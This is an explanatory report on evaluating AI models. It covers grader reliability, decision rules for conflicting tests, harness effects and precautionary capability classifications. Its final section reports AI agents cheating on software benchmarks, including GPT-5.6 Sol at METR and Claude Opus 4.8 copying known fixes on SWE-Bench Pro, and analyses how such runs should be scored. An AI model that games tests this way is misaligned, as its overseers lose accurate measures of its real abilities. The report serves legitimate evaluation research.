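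A high rate of agreement doesn't remove this limit, because much of the agreement can be chance. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, a grader that passes a random 90 per cent of the answers will agree with the correct verdict 82 per cent of the time. Yet its grades are uncorrelated with the correct verdicts (ρ = 0), so they save no human work.

Uncorrected grades can also rank good models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 10. The grader marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. Model A matches it on the 80 and on the 15 questions they both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B answers more questions correctly but scores 90, because it shares only 10 of the grader's mistakes.

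In experiments on multiple-choice questions and pairs of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving was below a factor of two in nearly every case, and often well below. On the multiple-choice questions, the exceptions were strong models grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The factor-of-two limit on the saving doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the task. Checking whether an answer states the right excess is easier than finding the excess in a 40-page insurance policy, especially if the grader has a reference answer. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. It also rises when the tested model is weak, but evaluators most need help with new models that may be better than any available grader.

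Lee, Zeng and colleagues asked when their correction gives a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 per cent for the correction to help at all. If both are 90 per cent, it helps when the true rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

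### Do panels of model graders help?

As with human graders, a majority vote helps only if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but this falls to 80 per cent if they share all their errors. Model graders are cheap enough to use in large panels, but their errors may overlap heavily.

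*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as graders and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two graders' errors. If r is that correlation, k graders are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which gives 2.2 for this panel. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

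In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten open models was equivalent to 3.5 independent graders, so a unanimous vote of ten is much weaker evidence than it looks. Neither shared model family nor shared prompt style explained most of the overlap in the models' errors, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The researchers also warn against counting votes as separate observations, since ten graders who compare 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs.

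Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors and how much accuracy a jury added. They formed some juries by asking one model the same question several times with more randomness. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on the tricky pairs and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five.

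Those three figures make a weak example, because random guessing would be right half the time. If a grader is usually wrong, taking the majority of independent votes should lower accuracy, to about 44 per cent with three votes. The comparison across all the repeated-vote juries is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off from the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on the tricky pairs and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set. Predictions that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8 and 0.4 points.

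By the same formula, if three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between them is 0.7, their majority vote is right 80.5 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, as in the panel of nine, it is right about 83 per cent of the time. In Yang and colleagues' audit, juries of different models also did worse than independent graders would have. A mixed panel may still reduce the influence of one model family's favouritism, which accuracy figures alone wouldn't show.

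A panel may be more useful for finding answers and criteria that need attention. Liu and colleagues' model scored 0.307 on HealthBench when trained on the average score from two graders, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it scored when trained with each grader alone. Ignoring the roughly 5 per cent of responses on which the graders disagreed most during training raised the score to 0.347. An evaluator can't ignore such answers, because leaving out the hardest cases changes the test, but can send them to a person.

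*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement to remove criteria instead. It kept only the criteria that a panel applied consistently, and on one benchmark the remaining grades' agreement with human grades rose from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. The paper cautions that two graders are too few for this. The method would also tend to remove criteria such as clarity, which the insurance company's customers care about even if graders can't agree on it.

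### 880 ways to rate depression

If agreement is a rough guide to quality, an evaluator could choose a grader by how consistent its ratings are. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested this idea with 189 recorded interviews. Before each interview, the participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores each of eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen, and 30 per cent of the participants screened positive.

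Lin had language models estimate the same score from the transcripts. He ran all 880 combinations of 11 open models, five wordings of the instructions, two versions of the transcript (with and without the interviewer's words) and eight ways of asking for and scoring the answers on every interview. He preregistered the study and fixed the analysis code before comparing any rating with the questionnaires.

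The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variation in scores, while lasting differences between participants explained 10.5 per cent. No participant got the same verdict from all 880 configurations. One participant with a questionnaire score of only 5 screened positive in half of them. Lin selected the 540 configurations that ranked participants reasonably well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.70. Two configurations chosen at random from this group still gave opposite verdicts for 40 per cent of participants.

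Most of that disagreement came from differences in how severely the models graded. Typical configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who screened positive on the questionnaire, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

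The ratings were very consistent internally, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Alpha measures how closely the eight symptom scores rise and fall together. Across configurations, however, alpha had almost no correlation with how well a configuration ranked participants (0.02, and −0.06 in a second set of 86 interviews). A model that forms one overall impression of a person can give eight matching scores whether that impression is right or wrong. Among configurations of the same model, more consistent ones tended to rank participants better, but that doesn't help someone choose between models.

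Agreement between different wordings of the instructions was a better sign, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.67 in the two sets of interviews. A rating that changes with the wording is probably unreliable. Lin also used this agreement to choose a configuration of each model without looking at any questionnaires, but the chosen configuration beat a plain default (the questionnaire's own wording, with numbers for answers) in only 5 of the 11 models.

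A few questionnaires helped much more. In an exploratory analysis, Lin used 40 participants' questionnaires to reset each configuration's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and disagreement fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Some disagreement remained because a new threshold changes how many people a model flags but not the order in which it ranks them.

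The second set of interviews supported five of the six preregistered predictions it could test. All the models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and gave their ratings without reasoning first, so larger ones may vary less. The questionnaire is also a screening tool, not a diagnostic one. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed more.

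### What the protocol has to fix

The protocol should name the exact version of the grader and the software that runs it. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21 per cent of its decisions changed. A newer release isn't necessarily a better grader. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next, and no grader was best on all four of their datasets. If the supplier retires the grader during a test, the company should validate the replacement and regrade every answer with it.

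The protocol should also include the full prompt, with the rubric, any reference answers, the verdict format and the order in which answers appear. It needs a rule for replies that the parser can't read, so that they are never silently counted as a pass, a fail or a vote for one of the answers. Keeping the raw replies lets someone else check how often the parser failed.

Experts need to grade the validation sample without seeing the grading model's grades, and the sample needs to consist of answers that nobody used to adjust the prompt. The company can calculate the sample size from the margin of error it can accept. The split between good and bad answers also matters. For a grader with the error rates in the worked example, the rule that Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose would make about two-thirds of the sample bad answers, because the grader makes more mistakes on bad answers and the model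 being tested gives more of them.

Finally, the protocol should specify which answers go to a human reviewer. Sensible triggers include an unreadable verdict, a choice that changes when the answers swap places, and a disagreement between two graders. In Lin's study, the majority vote of the recalibrated configurations was correct for 78 per cent of all participants, and for 86 per cent of those on whom at least four-fifths of the configurations agreed. But 47 per cent of participants with a positive questionnaire fell outside this high-agreement group, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. Reviewers of the remaining cases would therefore see a large share of the participants who most needed attention.

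Graders can all agree and still be wrong, so people should also check a random sample of the undisputed answers. The company then has to measure the sensitivity and specificity of the whole procedure, including the human reviews, because the model grader's error rates no longer describe the grades counted in the total.

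## Which result counts when two tests or set-ups disagree?

After settling every disputed grade, the insurance company has one total per test, but the multiple-choice exam and the customers' own questions might still rank its model and a rival in opposite orders. Better grading won't resolve this conflict, because both results may be right, so the company needs a decision rule that covers both tests.

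Drug regulators face the same problem whenever a drug improves one outcome of a trial but not another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes most of the possible rules in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for drug companies.

### Ranking, combining and weighting tests

The simplest rule is to name one primary test in advance and base the decision on its result alone. The insurance company would probably choose the customers' questions, since it wants a model that can answer them. It would still publish the exam result, but a model that failed on the questions would fail overall, even with a good exam score. The drawback is that the company has to ignore the exam result when deciding, even when it is strong evidence.

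The other tests can have a limited role if the evaluator goes through them in a fixed order and stops drawing conclusions at the first failure. In the FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing.) The second result looks very convincing, but it doesn't count because the first test failed. The order therefore matters a great deal, and the FDA admits that the best one is often impossible to know beforehand.

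Some conclusions require success on more than one measure. A migraine drug trial, for example, may require the drug to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. For a burn treatment, either faster healing or less scarring might be enough. The choice between these rules depends on what patients need and can't be made by statistics alone. The insurance company would likewise want a model that is both accurate and discreet, so the model would have to succeed on both.

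A weighted score lets a good result make up for a bad one. If the exam and the customers' questions count equally, a model with 90 on the exam and 50 on the questions gets 70, the same as a model with 70 on both. The FDA warns that a combined outcome can improve mainly because of its least important part, even while a more important part gets worse, and it wants trial reports to include each part separately. A rule can also require some results while allowing failures on others. For example, one scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis requires improvement on two specific features and on at least three of five others.

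### Error rates for five tests

Suppose the company runs five tests of whether a model will reveal one customer's details to another. Each test raises an alarm for 5 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of leaky ones, and the tests' errors are independent. The company could set the number of alarms needed to reject a model anywhere from one to five.

| Alarms needed to reject | Safe models rejected | Leaky models caught |
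|---|---|---|
| 1 (any alarm suffices) | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 0.1% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 73.7% |
| 5 (all must agree) | 0.00003% | 32.8% |

The top row comes from 1 − 0.95⁵ and 1 − 0.2⁵, and the bottom row from 0.05⁵ and 0.8⁵. Requiring two or three alarms out of five produces fewer false alarms and catches more real problems than relying on a single test. The names can be confusing, since "the model must pass all five tests" is the same rule as "any alarm suffices".

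The right number of alarms depends on how costly each mistake is. If p is the share of models that leak, the company should reject a model with k alarms when:

p × P(k alarms if leaky) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(k alarms if safe) × cost of a false alarm

Exactly one alarm occurs for 20.4 per cent of safe models and only 0.64 per cent of leaky ones. If one model in ten leaks, rejecting on one alarm therefore makes sense only if a miss is at least 286 times as bad as a false alarm. Rejecting on two alarms makes sense if a miss is about four times as bad, and rejecting on three makes sense even if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss. A company that fears a ruinous leak might reasonably reject on any alarm, but it would then reject more than a fifth of all safe models.

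It could also make each test stricter. The Bonferroni method divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so each of the five gets a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the chance that a safe model sets off at least one of them is 4.9 per cent. If the test scores follow bell curves, each test would catch about 56 per cent of leaky models instead of 80, but the five together would still catch 98 per cent.

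These figures would be much less impressive if the tests shared their errors. Suppose all five tests give the same result half the time and are independent the other half, which makes the correlation between any two 0.5. The any-alarm rule then rejects 14 per cent of safe models and catches 90 per cent of leaky ones, while the all-must-agree rule rejects 2.5 per cent and catches 56 per cent. With perfect correlation, every rule performs the same as a single test, rejecting 5 per cent of safe models and catching 80 per cent of leaky ones. Five tests built from the same set of prompts may be close to that. The Bonferroni correction still keeps false alarms within the limit when tests are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary.

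Running more tests raises the chance of a false win, just as it raises the chance of a false alarm. If each comparison between two equally good models has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the new one, a developer that tries ten independent benchmarks has a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one false win it could announce.

### When a result is inconclusive

A decision rule can have three verdicts. The insurance company could accept a model only if the whole 95 per cent range for its pass rate is above the pass mark of 65 per cent, reject it only if the whole range is below, and otherwise record "inconclusive" and ask more questions. Grader A passed 70 of the model's 100 answers, which gives a range of 61 to 79 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. If the pass rate stayed at 70 per cent, the company would need about 325 questions in total for a clear result.

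More testing gives a model more chances to pass. A model whose true rate is exactly 65 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of a clear pass on any one batch of questions. If the company judges each new batch separately, the chance of at least one clear pass in five batches is 12 per cent. So the rule needs to set a maximum number of batches and specify whether their results are combined.

The protocol also needs a default for a model whose results are still inconclusive when testing ends. This default affects how developers test. If it allows the model to be sold, the developer benefits from running a small test, because small tests are rarely conclusive. Keeping the model off the market instead gives the developer a reason to pay for a bigger test.

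### Combining repeated runs

An evaluator can combine repeated runs of one task by the same rules as separate tests. Over five runs, the agent with a 70 per cent success rate scores 17 per cent if it must succeed every time and 99.8 per cent if it must succeed at least once. As with the leak tests, these figures assume that the runs are independent. If the agent always failed the same tasks, both rules would give 70 per cent, so a large gap between the two scores means that the agent fails different tasks on different runs.

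OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, uses two rules to score repeated attempts. OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, in which models try to break into real web applications, it used the success rate of single attempts to measure consistency. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would score 93 per cent by the 12-attempt rule and 20 per cent by the single-attempt rule. One success might be enough for attackers who can practise in private, but attackers on a monitored network may be caught during their failed attempts.

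Princeton researchers write in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes, since a rare failure that deletes a database can matter more than frequent harmless ones.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Tests can also disagree when they use the same items and model but different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline.

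*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's creators, ARC Prize, reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so that they fit in the model's memory (compaction).

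| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this hardly matters because the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

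OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a harness could have such a large effect. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it uses both settings in its own products.

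ARC Prize uses its two scores to answer different questions. The Standard score shows how models compare when they all have the same interface. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. A company that plans to use Astra with those features should care more about the adapter score, at least if its work resembles short games with fixed rules. Someone ranking models needs the Standard score, or adapter scores for all of them.

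The Standard score isn't perfectly neutral either, because a common interface may handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning may hurt them more than models trained differently. ARC Prize replies that a future system with human-like general intelligence should be able to manage without special help. That is a good reason to keep the Standard harness for measuring progress towards such a system, but a weaker reason to use it to choose a product.

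The worst mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people shared Astra's 99.9 per cent alongside Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still has a very large lead, at 62.7 per cent to 7.8. Harnesses designed for one model can also erase differences between models. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level, up from a score of 30.2 per cent without it.

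ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels. This is better than averaging them, because the average of 81 per cent would not describe how either set-up performed.

### How much do harnesses and providers matter?

Astra's 37-point gap is unusually large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, studied the effect of changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. Even a difference of that size could easily change which of two models comes first.

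On a simpler benchmark, the set-up mattered much less. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the harness does little more than present them. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss model and got average scores between 74 and 80 per cent. It couldn't distinguish these differences from chance. A score of 77 per cent on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

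The provider that hosts an open model can affect its score more than the prompt does. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-4.6, which was fairly new at the time, scored about 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40 with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI found that providers served newer models worse than established ones. Some providers cut answers off early or refused requests because of rate limits, and Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. The low scores therefore partly measure the providers' faults, which makes them useful for choosing a provider but misleading about the model.

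The interface used to connect to a model can also affect the model's score. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference for its own model on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, depending on whether the evaluator used MiniMax's interface or the common one.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test. An evaluator who tries several set-ups and publishes the best score is also using an "any success suffices" rule. If five set-ups are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

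Five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after it went online, TNW reports. One of them, a cybersecurity score for Sol, doubled because the new figure used a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. Commenting on the post, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford described re-running tests under new conditions until the number improves as "benchmaxxing". The changes didn't all favour Astra, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

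### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" classifications

Mixed results matter most when a developer is using them to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. If a model reaches High, OpenAI doesn't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

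In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High for biological and chemical risks. The threshold is whether the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that it could. The test results pointed both ways:

- On questions about fixing laboratory procedures, the system scored below the median expert's 42 per cent.
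- On obscure practical knowledge, it beat 80 per cent of experts with doctorates, but not the experts' agreed answers.
- On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The outside testers had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which made a gain over o3 more likely.
- Experts who tried the system thought that it could greatly speed up trained researchers, but also that its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

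None of these tests gave the system to novices and measured what they could then do. OpenAI chose the High classification because its previous models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. It argued that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before. If ten successive models each improve by 3 points, and the test can't detect a 3-point change, none of those comparisons will show a significant increase, even though the last model will be 30 points better than the starting model.

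In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It used one test for each skill. Earlier models had missed at least one of the three thresholds, but GPT-5.3-Codex met them all. OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, since the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended network. It still applied the safeguards for High models because it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was one.

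A model has to pass all three skill tests before OpenAI considers it possibly High, but OpenAI then resolves any remaining doubt in favour of caution. Requiring all three passes can miss dangerous models. If 80 per cent of truly High models passed each test, and the tests were independent, only 51 per cent would pass all three. OpenAI reasons that a model without one of the skills can't do severe harm, so one failed test is enough to clear it, but a model can fail a test and still have the skill. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent calls test results a lower bound, because better prompts or tools might draw out more. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, also looks at other evidence, which may catch some of these cases.

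The scores behind such a decision can be close. GPT-5.3-Codex got 90 per cent on CVE-Bench, and its predecessor got 87. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, three times each, so the 3-point gap is about three attempts out of 102. A gap that small is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer model is more consistent.

OpenAI's evaluation of its Astra model shows how further testing can resolve an inconclusive result. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had concluded from the additional evidence that Astra meets the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra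 can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Should doubt count as danger?

The case for a precautionary default rests mostly on how much harm each mistake would do. If unnecessary safeguards do harm F and releasing a dangerous model without them does harm M, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). If M is 50 times F, that threshold is about 2 per cent. A company that waited for definitive evidence would be acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad, or as if a false alarm were worse. One member of OpenAI's staff, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing ChatGPT agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" even though nobody could be sure of the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised OpenAI's decision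 to use them in *Risky Business* and recommended the approach to other developers.

Waiting is also risky, because the evidence may arrive after the release. OpenAI had stricter security in place for Astra more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. This supports precaution, though it is a single case and OpenAI was judging its own model.

The main objection is that "cannot rule out" isn't a probability. Taken literally, it applies to almost any capable model, since no set of tests can prove that a skill is absent. A precautionary rule needs a stated trigger, such as OpenAI's three thresholds, and a description of the evidence that would lift the classification. Without those, the people in charge can use the phrase to justify any level of caution.

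Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. When a request to GPT-5.3-Codex looks risky, OpenAI sends it to a less capable model. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small share of traffic, according to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*. The safeguards for Astra are more disruptive. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that they may mistake ordinary activity for misuse and slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to security. For customers who reach the model through their own software, flagged tasks stop. People who defend computer networks are especially likely to be affected because their work looks much like an attacker's.

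A precautionary label can also be mistaken for a finding. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex says the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who later uses the date of that label to measure how fast AI is advancing will mistake a precaution for a measurement. Recording "treated as High" and "found to be High" as separate verdicts would prevent this.

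The benefit of precaution depends on the safeguards that the label triggers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's tests and safeguards, argues that the security standard for High models is vague and that outsiders can't check whether the company meets it. If that is right, the High label may protect people less than it implies. The safeguards would then need to be stronger and easier to verify, but the case for applying them early would still hold. A precautionary default seems right where a miss could cause severe and irreversible harm. It is much harder to defend for the insurance company's model, where a wrong answer is usually easy to correct and rejecting a good model also has drawbacks.

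## How should cheating, faults and refusals be scored?

In June, the non-profit research group METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got three very different answers, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
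| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of 11 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

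METR normally counts cheating as failure. That would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more. A figure of 270 hours is therefore far beyond what the suite can measure. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, and the top of the range rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure depends on METR having found all the cheating, because every missed case counts as a success. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

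METR still judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

### The same 100 runs under three rules

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds fairly in 50, succeeds by cheating in 20 and fails in 30. Its score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent.

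The evaluator may want to know how the agent would have done without any chance to cheat. The answer has to be between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on how many of the 20 cheating runs would have succeeded anyway. Discarding them gives the right answer only if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 80. That is unlikely if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks, as in this example:

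| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fair success | 45 | 5 |
| Success by cheating | 0 | 20 |
| Failure | 5 | 25 |

On hard tasks, the agent succeeded in 5 of the 30 runs in which it didn't cheat. At that rate, it would have succeeded fairly in about 3 of the 20 cheating runs, making its overall success rate 53 per cent. Discarding the cheating runs gives 62.5 per cent because it removes only hard runs, which makes the test easier.

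Even 53 per cent may be too high. If the agent cheats only after its honest attempts have failed, none of the 20 runs would have succeeded without cheating, and the correct figure is 50 per cent. If it takes shortcuts on tasks it could easily have solved, the figure could be close to 70. We can't tell from the 100 results alone which is true.

### How drug trials handle disrupted measurements

Patients in drug trials also do things that make their results hard to interpret, such as stopping the drug or taking another one. Regulators have an international guideline for these cases, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). An estimand is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. Defining it includes deciding how to handle intercurrent events. GMP Compliance's *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches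 Step 2b of the ICH Process* describes these as events after treatment starts that prevent researchers from observing the outcome or affect its meaning.

EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, gives the example of a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, which measured the change in patients' blood sugar over 24 weeks. The company proposed excluding all data from after a patient started rescue medication. But patients usually need rescue medication because their blood sugar is still too high, so the exclusion would remove later readings from the people the drug had helped least. Discarding cheating runs similarly removes the tasks on which an agent got stuck.

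The guideline describes five strategies, which ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, summarises. All five have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | When an agent cheats | Score for the 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome, whatever else the patient took | Accept the scoring program's result | 70% |
| Composite | Count the event itself as a bad outcome | Count cheating as failure | 50% |
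| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome had the event not happened | Estimate the result without the loophole | 50 to 70% |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Give credit for progress before the cheating | Depends on the partial credit |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would avoid the event on either treatment | Compare two models on tasks where neither would cheat | Needs a second model |

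Discarding runs in which the agent cheated isn't one of the five strategies. It treats cheating as missing data, which *Estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials E9(R1)* distinguishes from intercurrent events. A disk failure that destroys a log leaves the evaluator without a meaningful result, but after an agent cheats, the evaluator still has the result and needs to decide what it means.

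The right strategy depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because work that only appears finished is no use to it. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a particular skill needs the hypothetical result. Accepting the scoring program's result makes sense when only the outcome matters, as it might for a criminal who wants to take a server offline.

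Accepting every result also has a practical advantage. EIWG (2025), a working group on the guideline, reports that some statisticians see treatment policy as different from the other strategies because it can cover events nobody listed beforehand. The other strategies require the evaluator to define the event first.

Fleming (2025) objects that many trials now use the hypothetical, while-on-treatment and principal-stratum strategies for their main outcomes, even though these strategies rely on what happened after randomisation. Randomisation makes two groups of patients comparable, and sorting them by later behaviour can undo that. Similarly, two models start out comparable because they face the same tasks, but if the evaluator drops every task on which either one cheated, the models' behaviour determines which tasks remain.

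ECRIN also notes that trial protocols must name the main estimand and plan sensitivity analyses, which show how much the result depends on the assumptions behind it. METR's three figures are a good example because they show how much the result depends on the scoring rule. If all three had been close to 11 hours, the choice of rule would have made little difference.

### Copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro

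An evaluator can often measure directly how an agent would have scored without a loophole by closing it and repeating the test. For example, SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. Later versions of the code contain the fixes, which an agent may find online or in a copy of the project's history that the evaluator forgot to remove.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, a coding software company. Cursor used an auditing agent to read the logs and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, according to gmagazine.

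These figures allow a rough test of the scoring rules. Out of every 100 runs, about 87 succeeded, 55 with a retrieved fix and 32 without. Counting the retrieved fixes as failures would give a score of 32 per cent, while discarding those runs would give 32 out of 45, or about 71 per cent. Opus scored 73 per cent on the sealed test, so discarding came very close in this case, while counting the runs as failures would have underestimated its skill by about 40 points. This suggests that Opus looked up many fixes it could have worked out for itself.

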